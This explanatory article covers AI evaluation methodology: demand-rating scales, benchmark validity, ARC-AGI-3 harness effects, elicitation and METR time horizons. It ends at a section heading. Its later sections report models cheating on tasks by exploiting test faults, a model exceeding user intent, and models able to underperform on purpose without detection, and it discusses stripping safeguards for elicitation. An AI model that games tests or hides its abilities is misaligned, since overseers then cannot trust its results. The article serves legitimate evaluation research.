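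The researchers then collected 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate each item on all 18 scales. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 cases, with three people rating each case, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, averaging 0.86 on an agreement index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Before the discussion, the human raters' agreement with each other had averaged 0.83.

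Next, the researchers gave the items to 15 language models and drew a characteristic curve for each model on each scale, showing how its success rate falls as the demand rises. They define the model's ability as the area under this curve, which usually equals the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For example, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences, so it would be expected to succeed on only about half of the items at that level.

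A curve for one ability would be misleading if the model failed items because of their other demands. Ideally, the researchers would use only items that demand a single ability, but such items are rare. Testing every combination of levels is impractical, since 19 scales with six levels each have about 600 trillion combinations. The researchers therefore use a compromise called a dominant slice. To calculate a model's success at level 3 of an ability, for example, they include only items that are at level 3 for that ability and no higher for anything else. This left 3,785 of the 16,108 items for the Llama model's science curve.

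This rule limits the other demands without removing them. An item at level 4 for science knowledge may also require level 4 logical reasoning. A model with excellent knowledge but weak logic would fail it, and its knowledge curve would fall too early. The problem is smaller when there are few such items, but the curves still don't fully separate the abilities.

The method makes results less dependent on the mix of easy and hard items. The Llama model answered 62% of the items in its science slice correctly. If someone copied the 699 items at level 5 until there were 500 copies of each, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its estimated ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

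### Comparing abilities with demands

The 18 abilities form a model's ability profile, which researchers can compare with the demands of an item. In Zhou and colleagues' simplified example, a system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the system will fail, because the item requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. The system has much more of the third ability than the item requires, but this doesn't make up for the shortfall in the second. If the item's second demand were 1, the system would probably succeed.

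The comparison is harder when abilities and demands are close. If the item's demands were exactly (1, 2, 4, 2), the system would have about an even chance of meeting each one, and if the four were independent, it would meet them all only about 6% of the time. Whether abilities combine this way has to be tested, so the researchers made their predictions by training a separate statistical model on each system's results.

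The profiles also differ by type of model. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, did much better on logical and quantitative reasoning. More surprisingly, they also did better at understanding other minds, though the researchers advise caution because only about 300 items tested this.

### Many benchmarks measure too much or too little

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark isolates the ability its designers meant to test. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive if its items cover a wide range of levels of that ability, and specific if the items don't vary in their demands on other abilities. They found that many of the 20 benchmarks lacked sensitivity or specificity.

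The Civil Service Examination benchmark lacks specificity. Its designers present it as a test of logical reasoning, but its items also place considerable demands on almost everything else the rubrics cover, except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The reasoning section of LiveBench, which should measure only logical and spatial reasoning, has a similar fault. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, which test reasoning about time, lack sensitivity because their items cover too narrow a range of difficulty. This finding is less certain because none of the 18 scales is specifically about time, so the researchers had to judge these tests by related demands.

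A single ability can decide the score even if the test requires others, as long as those other demands are well within the abilities of the system under test. If a logic test requires reading at level 2, the reading will distort the results of a system whose reading ability is 2, but hardly affect those of a system whose reading ability is 5. The same benchmark could therefore be a good test of logic for large models but a poor one for small models.

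Differences in demand can also explain why researchers disagree about whether AI systems can reason. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, which helped produce the work, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another. The second benchmark requires harder logic, more abstraction or more specialised knowledge, while the model's ability is the same. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference in demand.

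### Can the scales predict success on new items?

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will solve. Zhou and colleagues tested this in three increasingly difficult ways: on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. They compared predictions from the demand ratings with those from two methods that used the text of the question. One was a small Llama model trained to predict success, and the other used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers.

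The table shows how well each method distinguished the items a model solved from those it failed. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones. Each figure is the chance that the method gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama model | Word embeddings |
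|---|---|---|---|
| New items, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the trained model at telling successes from failures, though using them took seconds of computing instead of hundreds of hours. On unfamiliar material, they were better. Their predicted probabilities were more accurate in both cases, differing from actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 for the trained model.

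Predictions were less reliable for the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the figure was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1, which solved more items than any other model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, which made it difficult to learn where the best models begin to fail. This shortage would be a bigger problem with later, stronger systems.

Good predictions don't prove that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities. The researchers got similar results with only six of the scales, and they acknowledge that an important part of the predictability comes from the extraneous factors. Some scales also overlap heavily in the collected items. Abstraction ratings, for example, correlated strongly with ratings for logical reasoning and critical thinking. The researchers reply that two demands can be distinct even if they usually occur together, as long as someone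 could write an item that is high on one and low on the other. That is a reasonable test of whether the concepts differ, but the two abilities will remain hard to estimate separately until enough such items are added.

In *Scales++*, a separate team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used ratings on 16 of the scales to choose a small but varied sample of items from a larger set. By testing models on 0.25% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, they predicted the full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. This suggests that the ratings contain real information about difficulty. It isn't an independent check of the scales, though, because the team used the same rubrics and also had GPT-4o apply them. Predicting a total score also doesn't require separating the abilities that contribute to it.

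*Nature* published Zhou and colleagues' study in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*). Microsoft's summary of the published version reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This percentage isn't comparable with the figures in the table, which measure something else. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o solved 71% of the items, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time. An accuracy of 88% is clearly better than that, but the improvement is smaller than it would seem without this baseline.

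### Problems with the scales themselves

The method moves much of the judgement in an evaluation from the choice of benchmark to the rubrics. Zhou and colleagues accept that ratings can't be checked against a correct answer, and that human raters aren't a gold standard. Their raters agreed least about knowledge of the social and applied sciences, partly because of gaps in expertise and cultural differences. All five raters had helped write the paper, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders would understand the rubrics the same way.

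GPT-4o rated the items, but it was also one of the 15 models under test and one of the two models that graded the answers. If it rated items as more demanding because it had difficulty with them, its failures would look more predictable than they should. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 on familiar tasks, at 0.88, but Llama-3.1-405B was close behind at 0.87, so any such effect was probably small. Repeating the ratings with an unrelated model would be a simple check.

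The items limit what the scales can measure. The researchers used only text and left out tasks that required long answers or had several valid ones, because these are hard to grade automatically. As a result, few items made high demands on verbal expression, so a model's profile gives little information about how well it writes.

Abilities identified in people may also not be the right ones for AI systems. Zhou and colleagues adapted their list from research on humans, animals and machines, and dropped some human abilities, such as processing speed, that they thought revealed little about AI. They chose not to derive a list from the behaviour of AI systems alone because the population of systems changes too quickly. Their levels still reflect how many people can do a task, and one that few people can do may be easy for a machine.

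*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) relies more heavily on human psychology. It recommends starting from a theory of how abilities are related and checking whether test results fit it. For example, scores for reasoning should correlate with those for working memory but not with those for social intelligence. If the results don't fit, either the test or the theory could be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models did better at both logic and understanding other minds. By the paper's standard, this might mean that their tests failed to separate the two abilities, or that the two are more closely connected in language models than psychologists believe they are in people. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

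## Does a score belong to the model or to the software around it?

Even an item that demands only one ability reaches the model through a harness. If the harness loses information the model needs, the score falls although the items and the model stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 shows how large this effect can be. It is a set of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence. In September 2026 the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

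### Games without instructions

The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there.

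The designers tried to keep acquired knowledge from affecting the result. The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the games "isolate abstract reasoning".

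The standard of comparison is human performance. About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, with no instructions and a single attempt, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, in which people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. On one game all ten players finished, while on another only two of 14 did.

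To score a level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the system took, a, with a human baseline, h, which is the median number among the people who completed that level. The system receives

(h / a)²

for the level, up to a cap of 115%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The final score is the average over all games.

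This formula combines success with efficiency. A score of 62.7% could come from a system that matches the human baseline on every level of 62.7% of the games and completes no levels in the others, or from one that finishes every level but takes about 26% more actions than the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think, run code and try plans in a simulation without lowering its score.

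### What the Standard harness discards

ARC Prize's own software, which it calls the Standard harness, sends every model the same short prompt, saying that the model is playing a game and should try to win. It provides no tools. After each move it returns the new grid as text. It carries the model's written reply forward to the next turn, so the model can leave notes for itself. Models should lose few points over answer format, because the software described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* accepts an action named in plain text and prompts the model again after an invalid structured reply.

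But a reasoning model's reply leaves out its private reasoning, which the developer usually hides from users. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) pointed out that the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit within that limit, while a game can last for hundreds of moves.

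OpenAI tested what would happen if its model GPT-5.6 Sol kept this information. It turned on two settings it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. One retains private reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says this is because Sol no longer had to interpret the game afresh before every move. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

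OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores and in the programming interface it recommends in the same post. But the 25 games are public and any customer can use the settings, so outsiders can repeat the experiment. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI doesn't report a score for each setting alone, so their separate contributions are unknown. The new score was still below the 48% OpenAI estimates for the average human tester on these games. Lost memory explains much of Sol's poor result, but probably not all of it.

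Under the Standard harness, a model's reasoning disappears after each move, so the model has to write down whatever it will need later. This is an auxiliary demand if the aim is to test whether the model can infer the rules of an unfamiliar game, but deciding what to remember may be part of the ability if the aim is to study how models cope with long tasks. The comparison with people doesn't settle whether note-taking should count as part of the ability. ARC Prize gave people and models the same information about the games, but the people didn't forget their train of thought after each move. They also had no scratch pad, while the models could keep written notes.

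### Why ARC Prize chose a minimal harness

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses, since they can contain the solution. To demonstrate this, it released one that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made, with no contribution from the model.

Less extreme harnesses can have a similar effect. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that gains from a custom harness don't carry over to new games. It argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need help designed for the task, since the people in the test centre didn't.

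The paper also takes the 97.1% as evidence that reading grids as text was not what held the models back. This conclusion is weaker, because the Duke harness let the model run code to retrieve and transform earlier grids, which may also have made the grids easier to read. The result shows that a model can handle the text format with such help, but not that the format does no harm without it.

The main objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, because they contain no hints about puzzle games and OpenAI developed them for its own products. OpenAI also trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning puts them in conditions they weren't trained for. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models under the settings people use in practice.

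François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, and found this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

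A shared interface doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because identical software can suit one company's model better than another's, just as identical prompts can. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, the official July scores of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol exaggerated the difference between the two models.

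But Sol's 38.3% doesn't show that it was better than Opus 5, because the two companies' figures come from different games. OpenAI used the public set, while official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so 13.3% is the proper baseline for the 38.3%. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April paper but as harder in its later testing policy. Sol's two scores fit the earlier description.

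### Astra's results in the two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features a developer designed for its model. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest $100. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

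| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

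The number of points the harness added depended on the reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter added about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Going from no effort to maximum effort added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, where Astra had almost no room left to improve.

Small differences in the table mean little. ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, and with 55 games, one game is worth about 1.8 points. All six Provider Adapter scores lie within 3.2 points of each other, less than the value of two games. The 99.9% at high effort is therefore poor evidence that high effort works better than maximum effort.

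The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% even in the bottom row, where the model is set to do no private reasoning and the harness should have none to retain. Unless some hidden reasoning remains at this setting, most of that gain must come from something else, perhaps compaction. This would be easy to test by running Astra with each of the two features switched on separately.

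Better memory also made the runs faster and cheaper. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort level in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter and took less than a third of the time. At maximum effort, the cost fell from about $475 to $315 a game. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

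### Two harnesses, two questions

ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests how well a model performs when it must manage its own notes through an interface that is the same for every company. The Provider Adapter tests how well it performs with the memory features its developer built. The second result is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra in Codex. A developer whose own software discards the model's reasoning may get performance closer to the first result.

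Neither harness tests the trained network alone, and what counts as "the model" depends partly on where a company puts its code. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company may run its own tools behind its interface, where outsiders can't see them. It also predicts that the best ideas from harnesses will move behind that interface. Prompting a model to reason step by step began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built such reasoning into o1. If OpenAI made retained reasoning a permanent part of its service, the same improvement would appear in the Standard harness and people would credit it to the model.

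Readers can't fairly compare one model's score from one harness with another model's score from the other. Many did this in September, when they set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the technology news site made the same mistake in its launch coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%. The apparent gain of 92.1 points falls to 54.9 when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37.2 points come from giving Astra, but not Sol, the Provider Adapter.

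The headline of TNW's correction goes too far the other way. OpenAI's two settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3% on the public games, so such software doesn't give every model a nearly perfect score. Astra's 99.9% required both a much stronger model and a harness that preserved its memory.

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, when it ran in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. The finding that it matched human efficiency therefore applies to Astra with that adapter and effort setting. The baseline is more demanding than it may sound, because ARC Prize calculates it only from people who completed the level.

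Readers can make the same mistake with later scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026, in a single ARC-AGI-3 column. Anyone comparing these figures with Astra's 62.7% first has to find out which harness produced them.

### When the model can write its own tools

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which lets a model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would patrol. A fourth program compared those predictions with what happened in the game. The paper *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports scores of up to 97.4% on the public games with this approach.

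Letting a model run code changes what its score measures, because ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted moves only in the real game. Suppose a model has written a simulation of a game with five keys. It can run a breadth-first search in the simulation, trying every one-move plan, then every two-move plan, and so on until it finds one that wins. There are 15,625 six-move plans alone, and trying them in the simulation doesn't add to the model's action count.

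Searching a simulation is useful only if the model has understood the rules, which it has to learn by playing. So PRO-LONG still tests exploration and understanding, but ordinary software does much of the planning. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no way to run code. To compare people with this system on equal terms, ARC Prize would have to test programmers with computers.

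A user who only wants the problem solved has little reason to care whether the network or a search program did the planning, but the difference matters to someone who wants to infer how the same model would plan where it can't write a simulation, such as in a negotiation. Running the model with and without code would show how much its success in the games depends on the tools.

### Withholding written reasoning on purpose

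The Standard harness limits memory as a side effect of being simple. An evaluator may also withhold a resource deliberately, to find out what a model can do without it. Written reasoning is a natural choice, since people who supervise a model can read what it writes but not what it works out internally. The evaluator could give a model the same problems twice, once with room to write out its steps and once with only the final answer allowed. Suppose the model solves 90% of a set of arithmetic problems with written steps and 30% without. The 30% indicates how much arithmetic it can do without writing. Reporting that figure as the model's skill at arithmetic would be a mistake, because in normal use the model can write out its steps.

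With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra could still write notes in its replies, and both harnesses let it build on earlier work. In the games that ARC Prize examined, it used its own compact algebraic shorthand to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and plans several moves long. These notes were effectively written reasoning, so the 96.7% isn't evidence that Astra could solve the games without it.

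Such notes might also explain a surprising result in the table, that Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2%) as with low effort (17.5%). At low effort, Astra may have done its thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discarded. With private reasoning off, it may have put more of its thinking into its replies, which the harness kept. This is only a guess, but comparing the notes from the two runs would test it.

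A stricter version of the test would let Astra reply only with its next move. That would stop it from using its notes for reasoning, but also from using them as memory, and a low score could then result from the loss of either. Problems that a model can answer in a single reply avoid this difficulty because they require no memory between turns.

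## Can ability be measured apart from inclination?

A model can also score badly because it declines the task. Suppose a model could find the flaw in 80% of the programs on a security test, but its developer has trained it not to help with break-ins, and it refuses nine requests in ten. If the refusals are random, it will score 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, the same as a model that attempts every program and finds the flaw in only 8%. A bank that fears someone will get around the refusals needs to know the 80% figure.

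An evaluator could try to recover that figure by scoring only the programs the model attempted. This works if refusals are unrelated to difficulty. But if the model refuses the requests that look most dangerous, and these are also the hardest, the score will overstate its ability.

Ability is also poor evidence of intent, since most locksmiths could burgle a house. OpenAI tested the two separately for GPT-5.6, the family of models that includes Sol. In the cybersecurity tests, the models found weaknesses in software but could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by themselves. In tests on programming tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Someone who read only the cybersecurity results would not learn about this tendency.

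### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. The simplest method is to switch off the safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards used in the public version, which refuses even to write a demonstration attack. In its safety update, OpenAI says the results reflect a special form of access called Daybreak Blue, not the default configuration.

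The 100% score is therefore relevant to a security firm with special access or a thief who has stolen the model, but an ordinary customer can't get that performance. Switching off safeguards also doesn't correct for memorisation. On a newer set of 20 flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

Some refusals come from the model's own training, so they remain when the filters are off. A developer can supply a version without that training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, received both the final model and a "railfree" version for its test of Sol. The name suggests fewer trained restrictions. This kind of version is a different network from the one the public uses, and the change may affect more than refusals. An evaluator can check by giving both versions harmless tasks. If the versions differ only in refusals, their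 scores should be about the same.

Better prompts and tools remove obstacles such as a confusing answer format or a harness that loses information. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries each new model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the larger test set. Keeping the two sets separate stops the evaluators from tailoring the harness to the test tasks. The result still depends on a harness that the public may not have.

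Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on examples of the task. This can overcome unwillingness and unfamiliarity, but it may also teach the skill it was supposed to reveal. If 20 examples raise the model's score from 10% to 70%, it probably had most of the ability already, but if the same gain takes 100,000 examples, it may have learned the skill from them. Fine-tuning a weaker model on the same examples is a useful control, because a similar improvement would suggest that the examples taught the skill. Results from fine-tuned models matter most when a developer publishes the network itself, since anyone can then train it further.

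A larger budget gives the model more computation, time or attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts, so most of its failures must have come from tasks it could rarely solve rather than from bad luck. Extra attempts help only if the user can recognise the successful one.

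These methods suit tests of ability, but they can spoil a test of inclination. Urging a model to do whatever it takes to succeed is a reasonable way to find its limits, but it also changes what the model tends to do. A test of inclination has to use the instructions the model would receive in practice, or vary them deliberately and report the result for each version.

A model might also underperform on purpose, for instance if a high score would lead to restrictions on its use. A low score would then be poor evidence that the model is too weak to be dangerous, though a high score would still be good evidence of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to, but this doesn't show that it does so unprompted. Fine-tuning offers some protection. In 2024, Greenblatt and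 colleagues trained models to hide certain abilities and found that further training on a few good examples often restored them fully. But a model that hid an ability for its own reasons might respond differently from one trained to hide it. Fine-tuning also requires good examples or a reliable way to score attempts, and evaluators may have neither for the hardest tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

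METR's best-known measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that METR predicts a model will complete with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ in other fields. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to complete it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. If no human attempt has succeeded, a researcher usually estimates the length. These lengths are rough. METR calculates that about 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

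The model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the probability of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% time horizon and β how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the psychometric ability curve described earlier, with the logarithm of h as the model's ability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a 2-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an 8-hour task.

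METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Its roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. To keep large families from dominating, METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts and fits the curve to each sample.

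The curve describes an average, and individual tasks can differ from it widely. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates become unreliable for the strongest models because METR has few long tasks, and none over 30 hours. METR warns against relying on horizons above 16 hours. Near that limit, even results on easy tasks can change the estimate. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. A separate fitting error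 had raised the horizons of recent models by making their curves too shallow. METR corrected it in March 2026, lowering those horizons by up to 20%.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It estimated Sol's horizon in three ways that differ only in how they treat the runs where Sol cheated.

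| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Work that Sol completes within the rules |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol's success when it doesn't cheat |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Sol's success at passing by any means |

An example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails without cheating three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Based on this task alone, the evaluator could place the horizon below, at or above 20 hours.

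METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits a customer who needs work done within the rules. But the resulting score reflects conduct as well as skill. Sol may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved honestly, in which case 11.3 hours underestimates its ability.

Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated removes conduct from the result only if Sol cheated at random. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and 71 hours is too high. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is between five and six years of full-time work.

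If cheating counts as success, the score measures how well Sol can get a pass mark. Finding and exploiting a fault in a test takes skill, and that skill may matter to someone worried about attacks on computer systems. But it isn't the skill the task was meant to test, and the time a human needs to complete the task doesn't show how hard it is to cheat. A model that cheats by finding the expected answer to a 20-hour task in ten minutes hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of work.

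METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Two of them are far above the 16-hour limit, and the interval around the third extends well past it. All three also depend on METR having found the cheating, because any it missed would count as honest success. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not purely a property of Sol. Fixing the faults and rerunning the affected tasks would produce better evidence than any of these ways of scoring the old runs.

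METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research ability, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied, because its own test was inconclusive. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the report as formal oversight.

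### An ideal interval for each task

If conduct affects results this much, evaluators could measure it separately from ability and use both measurements to predict what a model will do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task its own ideal interval, the band of likely success described earlier. In one example, a model has to choose the pot with more money but is biased towards red. If the red pot contains $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. Raising the blue pot to $200 widens the interval, because a model with a much stronger preference for red can still choose correctly.

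Their formula is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, a is the steepness of the curve, and A is the factor that rescales its peak to 1. The researchers make the curve steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps P close to one half at each end.

In the choice between three gambles described earlier, the ideal interval runs from −3 to 1 on a scale where −3 is reckless and 3 is extremely cautious. With a basic steepness of 1, a model at −1 is certain to choose well. The probability is about 90% for a model at 0, 54% at 1 and 4% at 3. If more of a quality never does harm, u is infinite, the last factor equals 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary ability curve, so the same mathematics can describe both abilities and propensities.

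To measure propensities, the researchers wrote roughly 250 questions for each of four traits and made them easy, so that lack of ability would not affect the answers much. They then instructed each model to show a trait at one of seven levels and compared the instructed level with the measured one. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation was at least 0.9. This supports the scale but also shows how easily instructions can change a propensity, so a result under one set of instructions may not apply under another.

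The researchers next tested whether including propensities improves predictions of a model's success. They used 360 questions about short passages, and the passages didn't contain the answers to half of them. A model that tends to answer when it doesn't know will often get those questions wrong. One statistical predictor received ratings of each question on Zhou and colleagues' 18 ability scales, and a second received both those ratings and ratings of the propensities involved. For models told to be neither rash nor timid, the chance that the predictor ranked a random success above a random failure averaged 0.673 with ability ratings alone and 0.693 with both.

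On six existing benchmarks, the gain was a similar 0.019 when the researchers predicted results for a benchmark they had left out of the training data, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. When the training data included questions from the same benchmark, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. For question answering, then, measuring propensities as well as abilities improves predictions a little, mainly on unfamiliar material. The researchers expect larger effects in long tasks and social situations. Sol's cheating suggests they may be right about long tasks, but they have not tested this.

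The measurements are still imprecise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, a follow-up from October 2026, extends the method to 28 propensities, including altruism, conscientiousness and the need for power. One language model wrote each question for a particular interval, and another rated the question's interval without seeing the intended one. The intended and rated intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of the 8,374 questions and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. An error of one level is substantial on a seven-level scale. Each question was also rated only on the propensity it was written for, so the study doesn't show whether a question about altruism also depends on, say, agreeableness.

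### A safe tool and a forbidden one

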